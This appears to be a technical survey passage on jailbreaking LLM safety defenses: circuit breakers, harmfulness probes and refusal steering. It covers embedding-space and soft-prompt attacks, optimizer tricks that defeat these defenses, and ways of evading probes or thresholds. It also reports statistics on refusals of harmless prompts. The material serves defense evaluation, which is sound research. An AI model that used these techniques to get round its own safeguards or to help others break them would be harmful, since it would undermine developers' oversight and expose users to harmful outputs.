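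Multi-turn conversations are harder to defend against. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) got harmful answers from the released Llama-3 circuit-breaker model in 54.2% of attempts by approaching the request over several turns. In the successful conversations they examined, the activations behind the harmful answers mostly lay near those of harmless text. Zou and colleagues had limited their claims to single-turn prompts.

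In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) computed the direction that best separated harmful conversations from harmless ones for each of three multi-turn attack methods on three models. The directions were only weakly to moderately similar across methods, and a direction from one method separated conversations from another less well. This isn't a direct test of what RR relies on, because they measured activations at the end of the user's message, not during the answer. It is still evidence against the idea that harmfulness has one location that a single set of examples will cover.

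One remedy is to add more kinds of attack to the circuit breaker set. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added multi-turn conversations when training Llama-3. The success rate of one multi-turn attack fell from 58.5% to 16.5%, but the refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts rose from 6.8% to 23.6%. They explain the rise by showing that harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as the health effects of a drug, have activations that lie among the harmful ones, so RR disrupts both. They didn't report a version trained only on single-turn data, so some of the rise may come from RR itself or from their choice of retain set.

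Circuit breakers have to generalize further to stop soft prompts, because every example in the circuit breaker set is text and a soft prompt can produce activations that no text would. The attacker also searches for activations the defense misses, so a defense that covers nearly all harmful activations may still fail if the search can reach the rest.

### The results of June 2024

Zou and colleagues tested RR on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with HarmBench requests. They scored answers with HarmBench's judge and checked its classifications by hand. They compared RR with R2D2, a version of Mistral that Mazeika and colleagues had trained against GCG. The table gives ASR in percent, then two capability scores, where higher is better. AutoDAN, TAP-T and PAIR are automated text attacks. In the prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer.

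| Attack | Llama-3 | Llama-3 + RR | Cygnet | Mistral | Mistral + RR | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 12.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 57.8 | 4.9 | 16.5 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 8.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 77.4 | 6.8 | 14.2 |
| AutoDAN | 3.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 93.4 | 0.0 | 21.1 |
| TAP-T | 17.4 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 85.8 | 17.5 | 68.7 |
| PAIR | 18.7 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 23.3 | 59.9 |
| GCG | 44.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 88.7 | 11.2 | 7.8 |
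| Translated request | 19.3 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 34.1 | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| Prefilling | 84.9 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 95.0 | 4.9 | 46.9 |
| Embedding-space attack | 80.4 | 9.6 | 7.9 | 92.1 | 15.7 | 46.3 |
| Activation edit | 91.2 | 8.7 | 0.0 | 73.7 | 6.2 | 30.7 |
| Average | 38.1 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 76.7 | 9.8 | 31.7 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.05 | 8.00 | 8.21 | 7.60 | 7.53 | 6.00 |
| Open LLM average | 68.8 | 68.3 | 71.9 | 65.4 | 65.4 | 61.2 |

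RR lowered the success rate of every attack on both models and barely changed their capability scores. The comparison with R2D2 is the best support for the attack-agnostic argument. R2D2 does slightly better against GCG, the attack it trained on, and against translated requests. RR does better against every other attack, by a wide margin for prefilling and embedding-space attacks, even though its training included no attacks.

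Circuit breakers also reduced harmful answers to adversarial images. When Zou and colleagues forced Llama-3 to begin its reply with the name of a software tool, circuit breakers cut harmful tool calls by more than 80%.

Cygnet is a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B that combines circuit breakers with other methods for controlling activations, so its scores can't be attributed to RR alone. Zou and colleagues describe its reduction in harmful output as roughly two orders of magnitude, but the averages in the table give a factor of about 48. The embedding-space attack was the only one that still worked on Cygnet, and it accounts for all of the model's remaining average.

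Later results on newer models are less consistent. Chua and colleagues trained circuit breakers on two models as a baseline for their own method and ran four text attacks. The average ASR fell from 43.0% to 12.0% on Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 63.2% to 50.9% on Qwen2.5-7B. One of the four attacks succeeded at least as often on the defended Qwen as on the original. Researchers have little reason to tune a competing baseline carefully, so the Qwen figure may understate what RR can do on that model. Still, the result suggests that the 2024 settings don't carry over to every model.

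### What ordinary users lose

Capability tests don't measure whether a defense makes a model refuse more harmless requests. Zou and colleagues tested this on 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a refusal phrase or, for the defended models, if it was gibberish. With circuit breakers, the refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama-3. R2D2 refused 10.6% of the requests and Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model, refused 20.6%.

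Yousefpour and colleagues found a larger drop in compliance on harder harmless prompts. The released Llama-3 circuit-breaker model answered 52.4% of harmless prompts worded to look like attacks, against 92.0% for the original model. Its compliance did not drop on XSTest, but XSTest was in its retain set. When Yousefpour and colleagues trained their own circuit breakers on other data, Llama-3 still answered 89.2% of the lookalike prompts, so much of the drop seems to come from the training examples rather than the method.

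### Reading the activations instead of rerouting them

If harmful answers have recognizable activations, a developer could also leave the model unchanged and monitor its activations. Zou and colleagues tested this with harmfulness probes, which they trained on the same two sets of examples as RR. The probe checks the activations at every token of the answer. If it flags any token as harmful, the software stops the answer and replaces it with a refusal. They tried a linear probe and a small neural network, and set the thresholds so that the probes would refuse about as many WildChat requests as the RR models did. The table gives the ASR in percent.

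| Model and attack | No defense | Linear probe | Neural probe | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, embedding-space attack | 92.1 | 16.3 | 13.0 | 15.7 |
| Mistral, average of five settings | 80.6 | 19.0 | 14.3 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3, embedding-space attack | 80.4 | 16.8 | 12.2 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3, average of five settings | 32.6 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 3.1 |

RR has the best averages, but the neural probe comes close, and on Mistral it stopped more embedding-space attacks than RR did. Zou and colleagues point out that the attacker in these tests didn't know about the probe or optimize against it. An adaptive attacker would add a loss term that rewards soft prompts the probe doesn't flag. RR is built into the model's weights, so an attacker who follows the defended model's gradients is already optimizing against it. The probe figures are therefore closer to a best case, and the small gap between the methods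 is weak evidence about which would withstand an adaptive attack.

### The embedding-space attack behind the 15.7% and 9.6%

Zou and colleagues call the embedding-space attack unrealistically strong, but they also use circuit breakers' robustness to it, and to activation edits, as a stand-in for robustness under worst-case assumptions about an attacker. How well it represents the worst case depends on how good the attack was.

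Zou and colleagues appended 20 vectors to each request, initialized every vector to the embedding of the letter x, and optimized them for up to 500 steps of plain gradient descent to make the model begin its answer by agreeing. They explain in their appendix that they stopped each run early, once the loss fell below 0.05 on Mistral or 0.01 on Llama-3, because further optimization sometimes made the answers less coherent.

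In their results for Mistral with circuit breakers, PAIR succeeded on 23.3% of requests and TAP-T on 17.5%, while the embedding-space attack, with full access to the model's gradients, succeeded on 15.7%. This should have raised doubts about the embedding-space search. The results aren't strictly contradictory, because PAIR can rewrite the whole request and the soft prompt only adds 20 vectors to it, but an attack meant to represent the worst case should succeed at least as often as attacks that use ordinary text. A month later, Schwinn and Geisler raised the embedding-space attack's success rate to 100% on both models.

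## How did embedding attacks break circuit breakers?

Zou and colleagues released the weights of their circuit-breaker models, so anyone could rerun their tests. In July 2024, Schwinn and Geisler reran the embedding-space attack with three changes and reached a 100% attack success rate on both models, without tuning the attack's settings. Two of the changes, signed gradient steps and judging 20 outputs per request, had already appeared five months earlier in *Soft Prompt Threats*.

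### Signs that the original attack was weak

An attacker who can set the input vectors to any value should get a harmful answer from almost any model that has only refusal training. Before either model had circuit breakers, the original attack succeeded on only 92.1% of requests for Mistral and 80.4% for Llama-3. Because it failed on about one in five requests even without circuit breakers on Llama-3, some of its failures against the defended model were probably not caused by the defense.

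The 80.4% isn't conclusive by itself. Zou and colleagues judged one answer per request, and such a strict count can understate how well an attack works. Under a similar count, the attack in *Soft Prompt Threats* reached only 68.5% on Llama 2.

The other attacks in the same evaluation are better evidence. The embedding-space attack tries to make the model write the kind of opening that the prefilling attack supplies, so an effective search should do at least about as well as prefilling. It did slightly worse on both undefended models, by 4.5 percentage points on Llama-3 and 2.9 on Mistral. On R2D2, the Mistral model trained against GCG, it trailed the text attack TAP-T by more, succeeding on 46.3% of requests compared with 68.7%.

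The attack's learning rates are also suspicious. Zou and colleagues multiplied the gradient at each step by 0.0001 for Mistral and by 0.001 for Llama-3. This tenfold difference between two models of similar size suggests that the search worked only in a narrow range, and Schwinn and Geisler found it very sensitive to the learning rate. Over 500 steps at 0.0001, a number in the soft prompt whose gradient averages 0.1 moves by at most 0.005. A signed search with steps of 0.001 can move the same number by up to 0.5 in 500 steps, however small the gradient.

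Circuit breakers might shrink the gradients. Activations often became much longer once the circuit breaker had fired, and the layers of these models rescale activations to a standard length before using them. A small change to a vector that is ten times longer has a tenth of the effect after rescaling, so the gradient that reaches the soft prompt is also about a tenth as large. A plain gradient search would then slow down on the requests where the defense was active, and the slowdown would look like robustness. Researchers who work on image classifiers call this gradient masking. That this happens with circuit breakers is only a conjecture, but it would explain why signed steps helped so much.

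Schwinn and Geisler cited the history of image classifiers as a reason for suspicion. Many defenses there did well in their designers' tests and then failed more careful ones, with adversarial training among the few exceptions. They conceded that this history might not fully apply to language models. In 2023, Schwinn and colleagues had already used a then-new defense to argue that language model research needed guidelines for evaluating robustness.

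### The three changes

Schwinn and Geisler replaced plain gradient descent with signed gradient descent. They started from the embeddings of an ordinary English passage that asks the model to comply, instead of a row of x's. They also generated 20 outputs per request instead of one and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful.

The table gives the ASR in percent on the two models with circuit breakers.

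| Attack | Mistral + RR | Llama-3 + RR |
|---|---|---|
| Original search, one output | 15.7 | 9.6 |
| New optimizer and starting point | 57.2 | 51.7 |
| New optimizer and starting point, any of 20 outputs | 100 | 100 |

The better search added about 42 percentage points on each model, and the more generous count added 43 on Mistral and 48 on Llama-3, so each accounted for roughly half of the increase.

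These rates reflect both the optimizer and the starting point. The optimizer probably accounts for most of the attack's success, because the starting point made little difference in *Soft Prompt Threats* and Zou and colleagues had found that their row of x's was a good starting point. But a passage that asks for compliance may push a model some way toward answering before any optimization, and nobody knows how much that mattered on these two models.

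Schwinn and Geisler also ran the modified attack on three models without circuit breakers, and it succeeded 100% of the time on each. The original attack had failed this control. The result shows that the modified attack can break an ordinary model every time, but models with and without the defense get the same score, so the score can't be used to rank them.

### What counting any success does to the rate

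If one try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

For 20 tries this gives:

| Chance per try | Chance of at least one success in 20 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 20% | 99% |

If each try has a 5% chance of success, the chance that all 20 fail is $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$, which leaves a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. By the same formula, if every request had had a 15.7% chance per try on Mistral and a 9.6% chance on Llama-3, counting a success in any of 20 outputs would have raised the original attack's success rates from those figures to 97% and 87%, with no change to the search.

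But requests differ, so a rate of 9.6% could also mean that the attack always works on about one request in ten and never on the others, in which case retrying would not raise it. Beyer and colleagues measured how far real models are from these extremes. They ran GCG for 250 steps on the first 100 HarmBench requests, then drew up to 50 answers per request. The last column shows the formula's prediction if every request has the same chance of success.

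| Model | One answer (%) | Any of 50 answers (%) | Formula (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20 | 87 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 | 79 | 100 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to recover after an agreeing opening | 4 | 52 | 87 |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2 | 11 | 64 |

Every model falls short of the formula, and the circuit-breaker model falls short by the most. Against this text attack, most requests had almost no chance of success, so asking again rarely helped. The embedding-space attack, by contrast, scored 100%. If an attacker makes 20 independent tries at each of 100 requests, with the same chance of success on every try, that chance must be about 22% to give even odds of breaking all 100. Retrying therefore can't explain a score of 100% if many requests were out of reach, so the modified search must have given nearly every request a substantial chance.

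The number of answers judged per request can also change which model or attack looks stronger. Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 when Beyer and colleagues judge one answer and less safe when they judge 50. They also tried a search that has no target string and only makes the model's first token as unpredictable as possible. On Llama 3.1, it broke fewer requests than the usual search with one answer (29% against 37%) but more with 50 (84% against 79%). With no attack, sampling 50 answers from Llama 3.1 broke 46% of the requests.

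Bullwinkel and colleagues also made 20 attempts, running 20 multi-turn conversations for each of ten objectives, but their 54.2% on the circuit-breaker model is the share of all conversations that succeeded. Counting each objective as broken after one success could only have raised the figure.

The formula also applies to a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flagged 5% of harmless outputs, and its mistakes were independent, 64% of requests would count as broken after 20 outputs each, even if every output were harmless. Schwinn and Geisler checked the judge's verdicts by hand, which matters much more when any one of 20 outputs can count as a break than when there is only one output.

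### What would be a fair comparison?

Schwinn and Geisler report a 100% attack success rate against circuit breakers, but this isn't directly comparable with the rates in the original evaluation. The closest like-for-like comparison is between the first two rows of their results, where the success rate rises from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral and from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama-3. That increase is enough to show that the original search was poor. A direct comparison with the 100% would need the original search's success rate with 20 outputs per request, which nobody seems to have published.

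More answers can only raise a best-of-$n$ rate, so Beyer and colleagues compare attacks at equal compute. By their estimate, a forward pass through a model takes 2 operations per parameter for each token, and a backward pass takes 4. One GCG optimization step takes as much compute as 92 answers, so extra answers add very little. Soft-prompt steps take much less compute. If the request, soft prompt and target string total 60 tokens, one step takes 360 operations per parameter, while 20 answers of 512 tokens take about 20,500, as much as 57 steps. The original attack ran for up to 500 steps, so judging 20 outputs would have added only about a tenth to its compute. A comparison at equal compute would therefore hardly favor the original number of outputs.

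How to count successful attacks also depends on the claim being tested. Zou and colleagues made a worst-case claim, and an attacker who holds the weights can generate 20 answers and keep the best, so any success should count. By that standard, the original attack success rates were far too low.

But undefended models also score 100% by the same count, so the remaining benefit of circuit breakers has to come from other measurements. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, attacks took ten times as many iterations with circuit breakers. The quality of the answers may also differ. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) credits circuit breakers with lowering the quality of successful attacks, but HarmBench's scoring rule doesn't measure that quality.

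This kind of confusion is common in the field. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) trace it to small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable judging, and argue that these problems can make it impossible to compare attacks and defenses fairly. Schwinn and Geisler co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent assessment of their dispute with Zou and colleagues.

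### Reruns and replies

*Accumulating attacks against circuit breaker*, an undated preprint by Nafis, partly supports these results. Nafis reran both versions of the attack on the Mistral model with circuit breakers. The original attack succeeded on 18.3% of requests, close to the published 15.7%, and the modified attack succeeded on 52.8%. The modified attack ran for up to 1,000 steps instead of 500 and stopped early only if the loss fell below 0.001, instead of 0.05.

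The 52.8% is hard to interpret because Nafis generated 20 responses per request but doesn't explain how they were combined. If the figure is the share of all responses that were harmful, it agrees well with Schwinn and Geisler's 57.2%. If it is the share of requests with at least one harmful response, it is far below their 100%. Nafis also checked samples of the judge's verdicts by hand and found 3 errors in 50 for the original attack and 40 in 250 for the modified one, but didn't record whether the judge had been too harsh or too lenient. The preprint also contradicts itself on whether refusals of harmless prompts are higher or lower with circuit breakers. Overall, the preprint is decent evidence that the original attack was weak, but poor evidence on whether the true rate is 100%.

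In December 2024, *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano et al.) separately reported 95% success against the Llama-3 circuit-breaker model with one soft prompt reused across requests.

Zou and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply. The version of their paper in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference held in December 2024, still gives 15.7% and 9.6% and doesn't cite the re-evaluation. Its introduction still presents the embedding-space attack as a proxy for the worst case, while the caption of its results table calls the attack unrealistically strong. That caption was already in the preprint of 12 July, before Schwinn and Geisler's report came out, so it isn't a response to their criticism.

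Dismissing embedding-space attacks as too unrealistic to matter fits badly with presenting a low attack success rate against them as an achievement. An unrealistic test can still usefully bound what weaker attackers could do, but only if the search comes close to the worst case. Zou and colleagues could drop the embedding-space figures and keep most of their case, which rests on text attacks, but they would lose the evidence for robustness to an attacker with full control of the input.

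### How later defenses handle the test

Papers on some later defenses that also train a model's activations cite this attack on circuit breakers and use embedding-space attacks as a standard test. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* describes circuit breakers as effective against many text attacks but less so against embedding-space attacks, citing Schwinn and Geisler's report. It tests its own defense against both kinds of attack, because an attacker who works on vectors can reach the whole embedding space.

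*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) presents another defense that trains a model's activations, and addresses what to do with a test that every model fails. Its evaluation uses harmful requests held out from the data set released with circuit breakers, each paired with a harmful answer. The attack adjusts the embeddings of the request itself, without appending anything, for 500 steps to make the first 16 tokens of the harmful answer more likely. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general chat model, then judges the result. With no limit on the attacker, the attack "essentially always" succeeded against every defense in the comparison.

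The team therefore weakened the attacker until they could tell the defenses apart. The usual method, limiting how far each vector may move from its original position, failed because successful attacks left the length and direction of the embeddings almost unchanged. A limit loose enough to permit any attack would therefore permit nearly all of them. Li and colleagues had also broken models with very small edits.

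Instead, the team limited how many numbers in each embedding the attacker could change. An embedding in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers. An attacker who controls 3.125% of them can change 112, at the same positions in every token. For a 20-token request, the attacker can change 2,240 numbers instead of 71,680. Raising the share step by step gives a curve for each defense, and a better defense withstands attackers who control a larger share.

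This is a clear improvement on the 2024 evaluation because the unrestricted attack doubles as a control. If it breaks everything, the search works, and a failure with 112 numbers per token is more likely to reflect the restriction or the defense. However, the restricted attacker doesn't match a real one, since someone with the weights can change all 3,584 numbers and someone with only a text box can't change any of them directly. The curves are useful for comparing defenses, but a low ASR at 3% control doesn't estimate the risk from either kind of attacker. A restricted search can also be under-optimized even when the unrestricted one works, because having fewer free numbers makes the problem harder.

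### How to recognize an under-optimized attack

Zou and colleagues could have found most of the problems in their own results. The easiest check is to run the attack on a model with no special defense, and a success rate well below 100% from an unconstrained attack needs an explanation. Comparing the attack with weaker ones takes little more effort, since an evaluator usually has those results already.

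The loss on failed requests is more informative than either comparison. If the loss is still high when the search stops, the model never came close to agreeing, and the failure reveals little about the defense. If the loss is low and the answer turns into gibberish, the search made the agreeing opening likely and the circuit breaker probably fired. The early-stopping rule of Zou and colleagues makes the two kinds of failure easy to count, because runs stopped early only once the agreeing opening was likely and otherwise used all 500 steps. Reporting them separately would have shown how much of the apparent robustness came from stalled searches.

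An evaluator should also repeat the search with different random seeds, because a single failed run could be due to an unlucky seed. Gupta and colleagues optimized universal soft prompts of 80 vectors on open models with five seeds and found the results "curiously sensitive to randomness". Success rates varied even on the model they had optimized against.

An attack can pass all of these checks and still be weak. If a defense shrinks the gradients, a plain gradient search could score 100% on the undefended model and stall on the defended one, and the control would not detect the problem. The evaluator has to vary the attack on the defended model, with another optimizer, a larger step size, more steps and a different starting point, and continue as long as the ASR rises. On Llama-3 with circuit breakers, two such changes raised the ASR more than fivefold before the count was changed.

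## What do these attacks show about defenses that steer activations?

Unlike circuit breakers, activation steering needs no retraining, so a developer can add it to a finished model in minutes. It should be an easy target for an embedding-space attack, because the edit to the activations is simple arithmetic that an attacker can optimize through. The experimental evidence for this is indirect. Researchers have attacked refusal steering with text and with edits to activations, and they have used soft prompts against models steered toward a topic. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 come close to testing a soft prompt against a model steered toward refusal, but none does.

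### Adding a refusal vector

Steering toward refusal needs a direction in activation space that goes with refusing. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran 720 harmful prompts through each model, separated the prompts it refused from those it answered, and recorded the activation $h$ at the last token of each prompt. The refusal vector at a given layer is the difference between the two averages:

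$$v = \mathrm{mean}(h \mid \text{refused}) - \mathrm{mean}(h \mid \text{answered})$$

While the model runs, the software adds a multiple of this vector to the activation at that layer:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

The number $\lambda$ is the steering strength. If the average activation is $(1, 3)$ for refused prompts and $(2, 1)$ for answered ones, then $v = (-1, 2)$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, an activation of $(2, 1)$ moves to $(1.5, 2)$, halfway to the refused average.

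A fixed steering vector shifts the model's activations the same way for every prompt, including harmless ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, it blocked every harmful prompt from seven kinds of text attack, but the model answered only 4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, down from 92.4%. With this defense, Gemma-2-9B stopped solving math problems altogether.

Later methods therefore adjust the steering to the input. CAST (conditional activation steering) measures the cosine similarity between the activation and a reference vector and adds the refusal vector only if the similarity falls below a threshold. When Sheng and colleagues tested CAST, all three of their models scored zero on two sets of math problems. They traced the failure on Llama-3.1-8B to the threshold, which put most math prompts on the harmful side. Another method, AdaSteer, adjusts the steering strength for each input.

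AlphaSteer replaces the fixed vector with a learned matrix $\Delta$:

$$h' = h + \lambda \Delta h$$

The matrix $\Delta$ should give roughly zero for a harmless prompt and roughly $v$ for a harmful one. Sheng and colleagues collected activations from about 14,000 harmless prompts and let $\Delta$ respond only to the 60% of directions in which these activations had the smallest components, so that its output for harmless prompts would be close to zero. They then fitted $\Delta$ by regression to map the activations of 2,000 harmful prompts to $v$. Fitting took 90 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for fine-tuning the model to refuse on the same data.

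The matrix is simpler than it looks. Every harmful prompt has the same regression target, so the formula for the solution makes every column of $\Delta$ a multiple of $v$. The steering rule is then equivalent to

$$h' = h + \lambda\,(w \cdot h)\,v$$

for some fixed vector $w$. In other words, AlphaSteer adds the ordinary refusal vector, multiplied by a score $w \cdot h$ that is near 0 for harmless prompts and near 1 for harmful ones. If an input made the score negative, the defense would push the model away from refusing.

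### Optimizing through the steering

An attacker with white-box access runs the same search as before, but on the steered model. The fixed vector doesn't depend on the input, so its derivative is zero. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the activation with respect to the soft prompt, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the steered activation. The gradient that reaches the soft prompt is

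$$J^\top g$$

for a fixed vector, exactly as it would be without steering. The only difference is that the model computes $g$ at the shifted activation. For AlphaSteer the gradient is

$$J^\top \big(g + \lambda\,(v \cdot g)\,w\big).$$

The extra term points along $w$, so it shows the attacker how to change the score that controls the steering.

The toy model with two-number embeddings illustrates the difference. Its activation starts at $h = (-0.5, 1)$, and it replies "Sure" when $2h_1 - 0.5h_2$ is positive. Without steering, the attacker needs seven signed steps of 0.1. One defense adds the vector $v = (-1, 0)$ with $\lambda = 1$, and a scaled version multiplies $v$ by $w \cdot h$, with $w = (0, 1)$.

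| Defense | Score at the start | Gain per step | Steps until "Sure" is more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.5 | 0.25 | 7 |
| Fixed vector | −3.5 | 0.25 | 15 |
| Scaled vector | −3.5 | 0.45 | 8 |

The fixed vector lowers the probability of "Sure" from 0.18 to 0.03, but the attacker just moves further in the same direction. The scaled vector starts out just as strong, but the attacker needs only one more step than with no defense. By the eighth step, the score $w \cdot h$ has fallen from 1 to 0.2, which removes most of the steering. Real models may behave differently because they compute the score at several layers and the soft prompt affects it only indirectly.

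The attacker also has many more free parameters than the defense has steering directions. A soft prompt of 16 vectors for Llama-3.1-8B, which uses 4,096-dimensional embeddings, has 65,536 free parameters. A fixed refusal vector pushes the activation along a single direction in a 4,096-dimensional space. Even a defense that steered all 32 layers would push along only 32 directions, and the attacker would need to offset those pushes while keeping the rest of the computation intact.

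This makes an attack plausible but doesn't prove that one exists. The attacker can't set activations freely, because they come out of layers the attacker doesn't control. The software can also repeat the push at every token the model writes, while the soft prompt stays in one place and influences later tokens only through attention. The same count would apply to any defense inside the network, so it can't explain why one holds up better than another.

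Thresholds can make a gradient-based attack fail even when the defense isn't robust. CAST's steering strength is either zero or its full value, and a small change to the input almost never moves it from one to the other. The gradient therefore gives no information about how to cross the threshold, so the search tries to overcome full-strength steering when a modest change to the input might have switched it off. Similarly, if a rule always moves the activation to a fixed score along some direction, the gradient gives no information about that direction. An attacker can get around CAST's threshold by adding the similarity itself to the loss, since it does have a gradient, or by replacing the jump with a smooth curve when computing gradients. Until an evaluator has tried this, a failed attack on a thresholded defense is weak evidence of robustness. AlphaSteer has no threshold, so this problem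 can't explain why an attack fails against it.

### A short text attack on AlphaSteer

Sheng and colleagues tested AlphaSteer on Llama-3.1-8B by running GCG for 200 steps with full access to the steering. The table also gives the result for GCG prompts from their main evaluation, which they apparently didn't optimize against each defense. The final loss measures how far the model still was from producing the target string.

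| Defense | GCG prompts in the main evaluation, blocked (%) | GCG with full access, blocked (%) | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 57.5 | 1.28 |
| Fixed refusal vector | 100 | 79.5 | 1.55 |
| AlphaSteer | 97 | 95.5 | 1.78 |

When attackers had access to the steering, the fixed vector blocked a fifth fewer attacks, as expected from the gradient argument. The access hardly affected AlphaSteer. Sheng and colleagues think steering that varies with the input slows GCG down by forcing it through a more complex geometry.

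The attack was weak, however. It failed on 57.5% of requests even with no defense, whereas Dubey and colleagues broke the same model on every request in a different set, using random noise and repeated tries. The attack's loss was also high. If it is averaged over the target tokens, as is usual, then 1.28 means the undefended model gave each token a probability of about 28%, and 1.78 means about 17% with AlphaSteer. The attack that Zou and colleagues ran on circuit breakers was also weak, but it stopped early only once the loss fell below 0.05. Sheng and colleagues also generated a single deterministic answer per request, so the attacker got no second try. Their result shows that AlphaSteer slows down a short text search, but it is little evidence of how well AlphaSteer would resist a soft prompt.

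Another experiment by Sheng and colleagues suggests a possible target for a stronger attack. They varied the steering strength against FlipAttack, which flips characters or words in the request. For one variant, AlphaSteer blocked 99% of attacks at its default strength of 0.5, 49% at 0.45 and 2% at 0.4. Because the push is $\lambda\,(w \cdot h)\,v$, lowering the score $w \cdot h$ by a fifth at every steered layer would weaken the push as much as reducing the strength from 0.5 to 0.4. They didn't test whether an attacker can find inputs that do this. A soft prompt would be a natural way to search for them, with a loss term that rewards a low score.

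Averaged over seven text attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaSteer blocked 91.9% and circuit breakers 84.4%. But the circuit breakers in this comparison were probably poorly tuned, because they cut the model's score on a set of school math problems from 81% to 48%, while Zou and colleagues had found almost no loss of capability.

### Breaking AdaSteer by editing activations

Chen, Dong and Xie (2026) attacked AdaSteer with more steering. In *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking*, they consider an attacker who can read and change activations at every layer but doesn't compute gradients. The attack first trains a linear probe at each layer on activations from 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. The probe gives an activation the score $u \cdot h + c$, which should be high when the model is about to answer and low when it is about to refuse. During the attack, the software shifts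 any activation with too low a score just far enough to reach a target $s$:

$$h' = h + \frac{\max(0,\; s - u \cdot h - c)}{\|u\|^2}\, u$$

The first version of the probe is biased because harmful and harmless prompts also differ in subject. Chen and colleagues reduce the bias over 20 rounds. In each round, they steer the model with the probe, have a judge label its answers to harmful prompts, add the new activations to the training data and refit the probe. They also set a separate target for each layer, because activations in late layers can be orders of magnitude longer than in early ones and a uniform target steers the early layers too strongly.

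Three judges scored the answers to 200 harmful requests for harmfulness from 0 to 1. With AdaSteer defending the models, the attack's average score was 0.77 on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.72 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.58 on Gemma-2-9B. It scored 0.71 on Gemma without AdaSteer, so the defense helped a little there. Two older steering attacks scored almost zero on the defended Gemma model, which would have seemed robust to an evaluator who tried only those.

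The method also worked on circuit breakers, averaging 0.83 on Mistral and 0.81 on Llama-3. Zou and colleagues edited activations in 2024 and succeeded on fewer than 9% of requests.

Chen and colleagues argue that a steering defense is unlikely to be stronger than fine-tuned defenses, because steering amounts to a very small adapter. They show that their own rule, when active, is equivalent to a rank-1 adapter plus a constant. This is suggestive, but a small change to a model can have a large effect. For example, the fixed refusal vector stops Gemma from doing math.

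A bigger limitation is that the attack changes the same activations that the defense changes. Anyone with that much control could also delete the code that adds the steering, so the result doesn't show whether AdaSteer can withstand hostile inputs. An embedding-space attack is a better test of this because it leaves the steering running.

### Soft prompts against steered topics

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) did optimize soft prompts against steered models in *Steerable by Design*, but the steering concerned topics. Suppose a developer adds a vector that makes a model bring up rivers in every reply. The attacker appends four free vectors to the user's instruction and tries to get a reply that doesn't mention rivers. The loss is

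$$\mathcal{L}(y^-) - 0.01\,\mathcal{L}(y^+),$$

where $y^-$ is a reference reply without the topic, $y^+$ is one with it, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the steered model's loss on each. Castillo and colleagues optimized one soft prompt per topic for 64 steps and tested it on ten instructions it hadn't seen. They repeated this for 50 topics from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods.

Castillo and colleagues mainly study Mancelle-3B, a model they trained from scratch to take steering signals through a separate channel that the text can't write to. For comparison, they steered three ordinary models of similar size with a difference-of-averages vector, built the same way as the refusal vector. A judge scored how strongly each reply expressed the topic, from 0 to 2. They also ran a restricted attack in which each soft vector had to be a weighted average of real token embeddings.

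| Model and steering | Free vectors, before and after attack | Averages of real tokens, before and after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, added vector | 0.48 → 0.41 | 0.51 → 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, added vector | 0.89 → 0.59 | 0.87 → 0.81 |
| SmolLM3-3B, added vector | 0.58 → 0.31 | 0.57 → 0.51 |
| Mancelle-3B, separate channel | 1.30 → 1.06 | 1.36 → 1.24 |

Replies with almost no steering score around 0.34 to 0.40, because some mention the topic anyway. Relative to that baseline, four free vectors undid all of the steering on SmolLM3 and more than half of it on Qwen. Steering had little effect on Pythia, so there was little to undo. The restricted attack barely affected the added vectors, even with four times as many steps, so most of the unrestricted attack's power came from leaving the region that real tokens span.

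These figures probably understate what a soft prompt can do to an added vector. The free attack's loss was still falling at step 64 for every method, and had fallen much further for the ordinary models than for Mancelle. Running the attack for 256 steps did not change Mancelle's score.

Mancelle's apparent robustness depends on which vectors the attacker can choose. Each of its tokens selects 15 vectors, an ordinary embedding and 14 others that go directly into higher layers. In the main test, the attacker could choose only the ordinary embedding, and the software derived the other 14 from it. When the attacker could choose all 15, the topic score fell from 1.33 to 0.38. Castillo and colleagues argue that the restriction makes the comparison between models fair, since ordinary models don't have the extra vectors. That is reasonable for a comparison, but an attacker with Mancelle's weights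 would have no reason to follow the restriction.

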